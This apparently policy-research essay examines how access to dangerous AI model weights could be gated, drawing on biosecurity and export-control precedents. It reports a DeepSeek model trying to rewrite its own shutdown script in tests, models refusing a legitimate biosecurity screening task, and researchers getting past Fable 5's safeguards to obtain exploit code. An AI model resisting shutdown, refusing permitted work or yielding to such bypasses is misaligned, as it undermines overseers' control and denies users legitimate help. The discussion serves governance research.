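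Google DeepMind and its spin-off Isomorphic Labs published a description of AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, but they withheld the code and weights and let scientists use the model only through a website. According to Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*, which reprints part of a *Nature* report, the company wanted to give researchers access while protecting its commercial interests. Scientists complained that they couldn't reproduce the results, and DeepMind promised an open-source version within six months.

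On 11 November 2024, Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3 for anyone to use non-commercially, but it gave the weights only to academics who requested them. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), the terms restrict use of the weights to non-commercial organisations, such as universities and research institutes. Goddard's mailing-list post, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024), said that applicants had to submit a form and that approval took two or three days.

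This gate seems to have controlled the file well. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of how consistently AlphaFold 3 performs on different types of processor, reports that the weights were still available only from Google DeepMind two years later. The study was published with its inputs and the model's predictions, but without the weights. This gate may have lasted so much longer than LLaMA's partly because academics have reputations to protect, and partly because people who wanted the capability soon needed the file less.

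The restrictions encouraged others to build substitutes. MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* describes a "global race" to produce a version that companies could use. The first version of the paper on Boltz-1, the MIT group's model, is dated 19 November 2024. That was eight days after DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 weights, but the group had followed the description DeepMind published in May, so about six months is a fairer measure of how long the work took.

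*Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained mainly on a public archive of protein structures, with the same cut-off date as AlphaFold 3. DeepMind used about four times as much computing time to train AlphaFold 3. Wohlwend and colleagues released Boltz-1's weights, code and data under the MIT licence, so companies could use the model too.

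A second reproduction of AlphaFold 3 took longer. Buntz (2025), in *OpenFold3 debuts as Apache-licensed protein co-folding model*, reported the preview release of OpenFold3 on 28 October 2025, about 17 months after DeepMind's paper. OpenFold (2025) then still listed full parity with AlphaFold 3 as a future feature. According to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, the team had done its best to replicate AlphaFold 3, but some differences remained. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium, a non-profit group of academic and industrial partners, released an update and the training data so that others could retrain the model.

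Estimates of how close the substitutes came to AlphaFold 3 depend partly on who tested them. Wohlwend and colleagues report that Boltz-1 matches its accuracy. The OpenFold Consortium calls OpenFold3 competitive on most kinds of task, but says it needs to improve at predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. Protenix's developers at ByteDance say that the first full version of their open model outperforms AlphaFold 3 when both have the same training cut-off, size and computing budget.

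Independent groups rate the substitutes less highly than their developers do. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* found that AlphaFold 3 generally beat Boltz-1 and another open model, Chai-1, at predicting how antibodies and T-cell receptors, two parts of the immune system, recognise their targets. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* puts the later Boltz-2 slightly below AlphaFold 3. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* cites a benchmark in which AlphaFold 3 succeeded on 47.9% of antibody tasks, well ahead of the other models. These tests focus on antibodies and similar molecules, where AlphaFold 3 seems to have its largest lead, so they may understate how well the substitutes do on other tasks.

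A drug company might care about the remaining gap between the substitute and the original, but a misuser only needs a substitute that is good enough for the intended misuse. If one is available without a gate, gating the better model achieves little.

AlphaFold 3 was unusually easy to replace in some ways. DeepMind had published its method, the main training data were public, and skilled academic groups wanted a free version. Because the restrictions were largely commercial, those groups had no safety reason not to build one. If a developer kept its method and data secret, others would probably take longer to imitate its model. But several companies already know how to build strong general-purpose models, and they release the weights. A gate on GLM-5.2, for example, would not have kept its rival Kimi K3 off the hubs.

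## Deciding which models need a gate

Publishers often gate models for commercial or legal reasons, so users must fill out a long form to get Meta's SAM 3.1, while GLM-5.3 has no gate. Using gates to restrict dangerous capabilities requires a rule for identifying the dangerous models. The older systems of control use four kinds of rule, and each has a weakness that would carry over to AI.

### Names, matches, thresholds and classes

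The Federal Select Agent Program works from a list of names. One entry covers rebuilt forms of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus that can replicate. A list is easy to apply because officials only have to check whether a laboratory has a listed virus, without proving each time that it is dangerous. But a list misses anything officials haven't added yet. SARS killed almost 800 people in the outbreak that ended in 2003, and the US government didn't list the virus until 2012. A list of AI models would fall behind much faster, since developers release new models every week and an uploader can rename an old one in seconds.

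DNA companies look for a match instead. Under US guidance from 2010, they should compare each order with public databases, 200 DNA letters at a time, and flag it if the closest match is a select agent. A 2023 revision set a goal of 50 letters, because a customer could order a dangerous gene in short pieces and join them up. Matching catches a dangerous sequence ordered under a harmless name, but it can miss an unfamiliar sequence that does the same damage. Carter describes a Microsoft study of how AI design tools could disguise sequences in this way. A hub could do the equivalent by comparing weights, as Iofinova and colleagues suggest, but this would miss a rival's model.

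Export controls often use technical thresholds. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted AI chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a data connection of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its connection was exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection of 400, and the department took a year to close the loophole. Unlike a list of named products, a threshold covers products that don't exist yet, but manufacturers can design new ones to fall just below it.

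The controls on human genomes cover a whole class of content. The Justice Department rule on bulk transfers applies once a dataset holds the genomes of more than 100 Americans, even with the names removed. Nobody has to judge how sensitive each file is, so the rule also covers plenty of harmless data. Controlling a class can also miss data outside it that reveals the same information. In 2008 researchers showed that they could sometimes use a genetic study's published group averages to tell whether a particular person had taken part. The NIH had been posting such averages openly and then took them down.

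### The American rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department put model weights on the export control list for the first time. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which was mainly about chips, would have required exporters to get a licence for the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and some close allies.

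The rule excluded published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best published model, so it would have covered fewer models as open models improved. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, complaining that it burdened American companies and insulted countries placed in a lower tier. The administration didn't argue that 10²⁶ was the wrong threshold, and the threshold was never tested in practice.

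A rough calculation suggests that the threshold would have missed a lot of models. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model is trained on. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, so it would cross the threshold only after training on about 52 trillion tokens. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which would put the crossing point higher still. A model that can turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks may therefore fall below the threshold.

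Specialised biological models fall much further below the threshold. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, or 1% of the threshold. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI allowed for this with a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order required developers to report such models but didn't limit who could have them. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

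Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and they can apply a compute threshold without testing whether the model will help with a weapon. Such thresholds are a reasonable way to choose which large models to examine more closely, but they are poor at identifying which ones are dangerous.

### Rating biological models

Several groups have tried to rate biological models by what they can do or by the data they were trained on. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, published a framework by Carter with four risk levels. The highest levels are for tools that could help someone design a more harmful pathogen.

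| NTI risk level | Example of a model | Who may have the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learned from a wide range of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that escape existing immunity | The same users, if they have a reason to need it |
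| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments to validate it | The same users, if they have a specific project that requires it |

Hosted access to a model needs only the checks for one level below the model's own, because the developer can still monitor how people use it. The licence for full models at levels 3 and 4 should forbid users from passing them on.

Carter names three things that raise a model's level on the scale: new experimental data, an ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and an ability to work across many organisms. These are matters of degree, and Carter says nobody has yet established a best practice for assigning the levels. Ideally, developers would assign them with experts who know where weapons programmes get stuck. Many academic groups can't get that help, so the person rating a model will often be someone who wants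 to publish it.

Even so, the levels would change which models need a gate. AlphaFold 3 does roughly what the level 1 example does, yet Google DeepMind makes academics apply for its weights. Evo 2, which was trained on genomes from across the tree of life, is closer to level 2, and anyone can download it. NTI's scheme would probably require a gate for Evo 2 instead of AlphaFold 3.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, start from the training data. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by what an AI model could learn from it:

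- BDL-0 is nearly all biological data, and has no restrictions.
- BDL-1 teaches a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. It includes plain genome sequences.
- BDL-2 covers traits such as host range and survival in the environment, for virus families likely to be able to cause pandemics in animals.
- BDL-3 covers how well viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or medicines.
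- BDL-4 covers variants from families likely to cause human pandemics that spread better, do more harm or evade immunity better than the natural virus.

Like the rule for human genomes, this one applies to a class of content, and it also covers model weights. Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to work with the most sensitive data on secured computers that block the export of weights trained on high-hazard data. These models would then not need a gate, because nobody could upload them to a hub.

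Some evidence suggests that data matters this much. ESM3's developers found that it did worse on tests about viruses when they left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses.

The proposal has two large gaps, both of which Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge in some form. It covers only newly created data, so it doesn't restrict the virus genomes already in public databases. It also assumes that a model learns much less from plain sequences than from experiments on what those sequences do. Some existing models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will fare, and if future models can also infer what the experiments would show, the levels would need to be redrawn.

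Current practice is far from either scheme. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* in September 2025, and NTI adapted its table of misuse scenarios from it. The index put 13 of 57 leading tools in its highest-risk group, and eight of those 13 were fully open. Gating those eight now would not restrict the versions already published, but it could still cover later and better ones.

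### Why a rating goes out of date

A pathogen's hazard is fairly stable, so officials can list it once and review the entry every few years. The hazard does shift a little, as with smallpox, which threatens more people now than it did when countries vaccinated everyone. People can also alter a pathogen, and the select agent rules account for this. They exempt a weakened strain of anthrax that vets use as a vaccine, but the exemption ends if someone restores the strain's ability to cause disease, which takes a laboratory and some skill.

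Altering a model is much easier. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on the human viruses that its developers had left out. It became better at predicting human virus sequences outside its training data, and at predicting which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. A rating of Evo 2 at its release would have covered a weaker model than the one people could make from it. This is a problem for NTI's levels, which depend partly on training data, because users can add the data later.

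Bloomfield and colleagues see their scheme as part of the answer. If access to the virus data needed for such retraining were restricted, developers would have less reason to worry about releasing a general model. This approach seems much less promising for hacking, since programmers learn from the same public code and vulnerability reports that a model would.

A model's hazard also depends on the tools connected to it. A language model that can only talk about proteins becomes more useful to both good and bad users when somebody connects it to design software or a robotic laboratory. Carter warns that biological tools connected to laboratory equipment may need extra oversight. The person who connects a model to these tools is often not the person who published its weights, and may do so a year after publication.

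If a publisher underestimates how dangerous a model is, it can't recall the weights after releasing them. It should therefore rate the model by what a moderately skilled user could get it to do with cheap retraining and ordinary tools, and leave some room for error.

### DeepSeek's comparison with its rivals

The danger a model poses also depends on what else people can download, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek bases its rule on this. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably steer a model or shut it down. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek rates a model separately in each area so that an average overall score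 doesn't mask one exceptional skill.

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* gives the three tiers:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model in the area concerned. DeepSeek may release their weights after the usual safety assessment.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the leading closed ones. They need a red-line analysis, which asks how close the model comes to a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept, as well as safeguards and stricter approval.
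- L3 models match or beat the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if the analysis finds a sufficient safety margin below the red line and staff put this in writing.

An ethics committee must approve the release of any L2 or L3 weights. It has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy also keeps the teams that test models separate from those that release them. That separation is useful, but a committee that includes managers and product staff will still feel commercial pressure.

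DeepSeek tests every model before release without the filters that surround its hosted service, because those filters don't come with the download. According to ChinaTechNews, the safety organisation Concordia AI found in November that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them. But the testers would also have to remove the model's trained-in refusals, because a user could do the same.

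If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Other Chinese developers are also considering removing dangerous abilities. Alibaba and Tencent have said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

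The same article, from a news site also known as Guancha, reports that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. DeepSeek's reasons and the policy's current status are unclear. The policy's tiers are still worth examining because other developers could adopt them.

The permitted level of danger may rise over time. Suppose that hacking ability is scored from 0 to 100, the red line is at 80, the best open model scores 50 and the best closed model scores 70. A DeepSeek model that scores 55 is L2 and gets a full review. A year later, a less careful company releases weights that score 85, and the best closed model scores 90. A DeepSeek model that scores 84 is now L1, so it doesn't require a red-line analysis even though it is above the red line.

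The benchmark lets the permitted level rise whenever somebody releases a new strongest model. DeepSeek's L1 releases can't raise it, since they are by definition weaker than something already available. If every developer followed DeepSeek's policy, each new strongest model would get a review, but one developer without a policy can raise the level for all the others. With open models four to seven months behind closed ones, the level could rise quickly enough that a model DeepSeek held back as L3 would become L1 within a year.

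There is still a good case for a relative benchmark. If anybody can download a stronger model, withholding a weaker one does little to hinder attackers, and it deprives hospitals and security teams that would have used it. Testers can also tell fairly reliably whether one model hacks better than another, whereas nobody knows which test score corresponds to a successful attack on a power grid. And a relative benchmark rises as published models improve, unlike a fixed figure such as 10²⁶. For similar reasons, the abandoned American rule exempted closed models weaker than the best published one.

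But a weaker model can still add to the danger. It may run on a laptop when the stronger one needs a rack of processors, or it may lack the stronger one's refusals. Twenty similar models are also harder to track than one. DeepSeek seems to have considered this. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek's staff record how likely and severe each harm is, how uncertain they are, and how much the model adds to the risk, both by itself and cumulatively. The policy also rules out any release whose remaining risk is unacceptable. These provisions could stop the release of the model that scores 84, if staff apply them strictly.

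It is hard to know from outside how strict they would be. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement, not fixed numerical limits, and hasn't promised to publish its full analysis of safety margins. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will always follow their own rules when safety conflicts with profit. A simple fix would be to require the red-line analysis for any model near the red line, whatever its rivals can do. Comparison with rivals could then determine how much other paperwork a release needs, but not whether anyone checks for serious danger.

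### One protein model and one language model

Boltz-1, the MIT group's substitute for AlphaFold 3, and GLM-5.3 show how differently these rules work. Neither has a gate.

| Rule | Boltz-1 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| List of named models | Covered only if someone adds it | Covered only if someone adds it |
| Match with known dangerous weights | Probably no match when new | Probably no match when new |
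| 2025 US threshold | Far below it, and published | Possibly below it, and published |
| NTI risk levels | Probably level 1 | Not a biological tool |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Some BDL-1 data, but already public | Covered only if trained on new pathogen data |
| RAND Europe index | The right kind of tool to score | Not a biological tool |
| DeepSeek's tiers | L2 or L3 when new, L1 now | L2 or L3 for hacking when new, unclear for biology |

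DeepSeek wrote its tiers for its own models, so applying them to these two takes some guesswork. For Boltz-1, the closest measure is how accurately it predicts structures, which is only loosely related to biological danger. Its developers say it matches AlphaFold 3, which would make it L3. It did worse than AlphaFold 3 in independent tests on antibodies, which would make it L2. Stronger open models have come out since, so the same weights would now be L1.

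GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model for hacking that several testers had seen, so it would have been at least L2. Z.ai's own figures don't settle whether it was L3, because it beat Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. An evaluator who relied on the flaw-finding test would have to withhold the weights unless there was a documented safety margin, while one who relied on the exploitation test could release them with safeguards and the committee's approval. Mythos 5 may not even belong in the comparison, because only selected organisations can use it.

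Most of the schemes designed for AI wouldn't apply to GLM-5.3, because they cover biology and the model's best-documented danger is hacking. DeepSeek's tiers do cover hacking, but they depend on expensive tests that a hub couldn't run on two million models. A hub could instead use simple signs, such as a large training run or pathogen data in the training material, to pick out perhaps a few dozen models a year, and ask for proper tests only on those. Publishers would have to declare their compute and data honestly, and the hub would still need someone to check those declarations.

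## Checking who is asking and why

A gate can restrict a dangerous model only if someone can tell which applicants should have it. A check can cover an applicant's identity, their affiliation with an institution that will answer for them, and whether their purpose is legitimate. People can pass one of these checks and fail another. A hobbyist may give a real name and a harmless plan but have no institution. A scientist planning an attack may have a valid passport, a university post and a long list of publications. Many gates on Hugging Face collect information on identity, affiliation and purpose, with almost no verification. In 1995, a supplier of bacteria did little more to verify what its customers said.

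### The man who ordered plague by mail

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio with ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), a non-profit that supplies microbes to researchers. The ATCC sold to laboratories rather than private individuals, so Harris gave his real name but wrote on the letterhead of an invented laboratory with his home address, and used his employer's registration number.

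The ATCC sent the vials. But Harris had phoned to ask why the delivery was taking so long, and the call made the staff suspicious. They alerted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and investigators found the unopened vials in the glove compartment of his car. Private citizens could legally own plague bacteria at the time, so prosecutors charged Harris with fraud over the way he had ordered them. He pleaded guilty to one count and got 18 months' probation.

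Harris used his real identity but lied about his affiliation, and a call to his employer would have exposed the lie. He said he wanted the bacteria for defensive research, as a genuine customer might have. An awkward phone conversation gave him away, but a click-through gate doesn't involve a conversation.

Congress responded in 1996 by ordering the government to regulate transfers of the most dangerous agents. From April 1997, both sender and recipient had to register with the CDC and complete a form for each shipment, so an invented letterhead was no longer enough to obtain them. These rules didn't cover laboratories that held dangerous agents without shipping them, and nobody checked the individuals who worked there. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended the rules to these laboratories and required checks on individuals.

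### Registration and FBI checks

A laboratory that wants plague bacteria today has to go through several steps:

1. The laboratory applies to the Federal Select Agent Program, listing the agents it wants, the rooms where it will keep them and the work it plans. It also names a responsible official, an employee with the authority to make colleagues follow the rules.
2. Everyone who will have access sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. The FBI searches its records for anything that disqualifies them by law, such as a felony conviction, illegal drug use or, for most foreigners, citizenship of a country that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism.
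3. The programme approves the laboratory and each person separately. A person's approval lasts up to three years.
4. For the most dangerous agents, which include plague, anthrax and Ebola, the laboratory must also assess whether each employee is trustworthy, both before granting access and afterwards.
5. The programme must approve each transfer before the supplier ships anything.

Harris would have failed at the first step, because he had no laboratory to register. The government can check identity, affiliation and purpose thoroughly because so few people need approval. The programme covers a little over 200 laboratories, and the FBI checks a few thousand people a year.

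Checking who is asking and why offers much less protection against insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had studied anthrax for the US Army for decades, mailed the anthrax letters of 2001. Ivins died in 2008 before a trial could test the evidence, and some scientists doubt the conclusion. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a real name, a responsible employer and a good reason to work with anthrax. He kept his access for years after the FBI checks began, because they looked for past crimes and he had a clean record.

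### How DNA suppliers screen their customers

Most orders for synthetic DNA fall outside the select agent rules. According to Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, no jurisdiction explicitly required suppliers to screen their customers as of July 2026, although a draft EU law might. Many suppliers screen customers anyway, partly because the US government has told federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen.

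Official advice on how to do it has converged. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, compare four policies from 2024, issued by the US and British governments, an industry consortium and the International Organization for Standardization. (The lead author also wrote NTI's framework for biological models.) All four tell suppliers to verify every customer's identity, but to look into legitimacy and purpose only when an order contains a "sequence of concern", meaning one that could help someone build a dangerous agent. IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva, has turned this advice into forms and instructions:

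1. A new customer gives a name, email address, phone number, shipping address, institution and website.
2. The supplier looks for the name on government watchlists, confirms that the email address works and belongs to the institution, and finds the shipping address on a map.
3. The supplier screens the ordered sequence. If it finds no sequence of concern, the customer faces no more questions.
4. If it finds one, it confirms the customer's identity more carefully, through a video call, a government-issued document or a commercial identity service.
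5. The customer supplies evidence of belonging to the research world, such as publications, a profile on the institution's website, a grant or a permit.
6. The customer describes the intended use in writing, and a biosafety officer at the institution signs the form if there is one.

The US health department's *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023) advises suppliers that still have doubts about an order to refuse it and contact the FBI. The warning signs it lists include a home address, an offer to pay more than the usual price, and a stated use that doesn't fit the customer's job.

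A DNA buyer doesn't strictly need to belong to an institution. In one of HHS's hypothetical examples, a hobbyist orders hundreds of short DNA pieces to her home. No piece is worrying alone, but together they would encode part of a virus that infects plum trees. She says she is working on data storage and hadn't noticed the link to the virus. The supplier ships the order after she sends a research plan, several published articles and a newspaper clipping about her taking part in a biology competition. A busy publisher on a model hub would probably have rejected her request without writing back.

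Customers from respected institutions can also face extra questions. In June 2025 CAISI's parent agency, NIST, ordered DNA designed for detecting mpox and smallpox. The supplier spotted the smallpox sequence and did follow-up screening on NIST.

These checks are less reliable in practice than the list suggests. Carter and colleagues call email checks unreliable because genuine researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses, even when they work at well-known universities. Watchlists produce false alarms when two people share a name, especially one that isn't written in the Latin alphabet. Customers asked to describe their purpose often write just "research purposes". Even a fuller answer may be hard to judge, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about the legitimate uses of another. The biosafety officer's signature is therefore valuable because it comes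 from someone who knows the project and has a job to lose. But some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process, so nobody there can sign.

Then there is the expense. Acelas and colleagues cite an estimate of £73 to check the legitimacy of a customer whose order has raised a flag, against 53 pence to screen the sequence. They tested whether AI could make the work cheaper, using profiles of 41 real researchers and an imaginary order for a sequence of concern from each. The screeners had to confirm where the person worked, whether it was a genuine life-science institution and whether the email domain belonged to it. They also searched sanctions lists and looked for related publications. The best AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the right call 90.2% of the time, and two human experts managed 89.0%. Checking a customer cost $14.04 by hand and $1.18 with the AI's help,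 including a person's final decision. (Acelas and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5 and some other models because they kept refusing the task on biosecurity grounds.)

The result is encouraging for honest customers but provides little evidence about impostors. Some of the 41 researchers worked at institutions under US restrictions, but none was pretending to be someone else. If a criminal orders in the name of a real virologist, the AI will find the virologist's impressive publication record. The email check is then the main obstacle, and it works less well in some places. *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026), which summarizes an earlier version of the study, notes that screeners missed more email problems with Chinese customers, who more often use personal addresses.

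A refused customer may also find a laxer supplier. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, cites expert estimates that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened.

### Export lists, end uses and nationality

An exporter begins with restricted-party screening, which means searching for the customer's name in the Consolidated Screening List. This list combines several US government lists of people and organisations under trade restrictions. The search takes seconds and catches anyone on a list who uses the listed name, but a front company set up last month will pass.

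For controlled items, the exporter must also ask about the purpose. HHS gives the example of a drug company outside the United States that orders DNA from a toxin-producing strain of *E. coli*. The supplier checks the list and finds neither the company nor the laboratory director who placed the order. It asks the director to explain the intended use and complete form BIS-711, a statement signed by the people who will buy and receive the goods. It then applies to the Commerce Department for a licence and ships only after receiving it. This lets government officials, who may know things about the buyer that the supplier doesn't, review the transaction before it happens, though the signature doesn't prove that the stated use is true.

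Deemed exports add a question about nationality. Before a foreign engineer in Texas learns how to make a controlled item, the employer may need a licence. What counts is the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review explains. The employer applies for a licence for that person and that technology, and usually has to explain how it will keep them away from anything the licence doesn't cover. (Foreigners with a US green card don't need one.)

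Employers can manage this because they have usually seen an engineer's passport and visa before the first day of work, and they have weeks or months to wait for the licence. Both conditions matter for what happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

### How the NIH admits researchers

The NIH asks a university to vouch for anyone who wants controlled-access genomic data:

1. A senior researcher applies through an account that their institution has registered with the NIH. Students and short-term staff can't apply themselves.
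2. The researcher chooses the datasets, describes the project and names the colleagues who will use the data. Collaborators at other institutions must make their own requests.
3. A signing official, who has the authority to commit the institution legally, reviews the application and signs it too.
4. A data access committee of government staff compares the project with what the volunteers agreed to. If they gave their DNA only for diabetes research, the committee should refuse a study of intelligence.
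5. Approval lasts a year, and the researcher has to report on the project to renew it.

The NIH does little to investigate applicants. The university has already hired the researcher and knows who they are, and its signing official makes the university responsible for what they do. The committee can then concentrate on whether the researcher's purpose fits what the volunteers consented to. A hacking model has no such consent to check against, so its publisher would have to decide which projects are acceptable.

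GISAID, an international database of influenza and coronavirus genomes, has a much lighter check. According to Carter's NTI framework, users register with an institutional email address and agree to the terms. This takes very little effort and lets scientists in most countries start work quickly during an outbreak. But an email address proves only that the user can read mail sent to it. Universities give addresses to thousands of first-year students, and criminals steal the passwords to these accounts.

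| System | Identity | Affiliation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | Fingerprints and FBI records | Registered laboratory | Planned work, reviewed at registration |
| DNA, ordinary order | Contact details and watchlists | Email domain and website | Not checked |
| DNA, sequence of concern | Video call, identity document or identity service | Evidence of research work | Written description, ideally with a biosafety officer's approval |
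| Controlled exports | Restricted-party lists, plus nationality for deemed exports | Details of the buyer's business | End-use statement and government licence |
| NIH genomic data | Account registered by the institution | Signing official | Committee review against consent |
| GISAID | Institutional email | The same email | Agreement to terms |
| Click-through gate on Hugging Face | Account email | Whatever the user types, if asked | Whatever the user types, if asked |

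### Anthropic's eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the US government.

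At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Lawyers disagree about whether export law permits such an order.

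The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, including Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed online. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow weakness.

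Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic tested the Amazon technique on other models and found that many weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

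Access returned in stages, beginning with Mythos 5 while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a group of organisations named in an annex to the letter. The exemption included these organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The group seems to have been smaller than before. Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using Mythos through Anthropic's invitation-only programme earlier that month, and Anthropic described the approved group as small.

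Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order entirely. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. Spencer Fane notes that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, which included reporting malicious activity to the government.

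### What a hub knows about its users

Sorting users by nationality would be even harder for a hub than for Anthropic. Anthropic bills many of its customers, so it has their payment details, but a free Hugging Face account needs little more than an email address and a username. An IP address shows at most which country someone is in, not their citizenship.

The account holder may not be the person using the model, either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that the order could also cover foreign staff who reached a model through an internal tool or automated program, without logging in to Anthropic. On a hub, an American company could pass a nationality check and then share the weights with employees in other countries.

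Online services can check identity, though. Anthropic had 90 minutes, but with a few months it could have hired one of the companies that many banks use to compare a photo of a passport with a live picture of the user's face. In 2025, OpenAI began asking for government-issued identification from developers who wanted some of its more advanced models. Such a check typically costs a dollar or two. A hub would only have to check accounts that asked for a dangerous model, and could do so before the first download.

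Nationality was also a poor test of who was dangerous. The order allowed an American criminal to access the model but barred a British hospital's security team and the foreign engineers who had built it. Anthropic could have obeyed the order by checking passports, but it would have learned little about anyone's intentions.

The partial reopening on 26 June is a more useful guide for hubs. The government avoided having to sort individuals by approving named organisations and letting them manage their own staff, much as the NIH relies on universities. Hugging Face can't easily copy this while its gates approve only individual accounts. It would need a way for an organisation to apply, accept responsibility for its members and remove those who leave.

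### Three steps up a ladder

NTI's framework is the most detailed proposal for checking people who want dangerous models, though it covers only biological tools. Carter adapted it from customer screening by DNA suppliers. The checks build up with the model's risk level:

- **Email and affiliation (level 2).** Software confirms that an email address or phone number works. The applicant shows a connection to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI, through an institutional address, a membership or a reasonable explanation.
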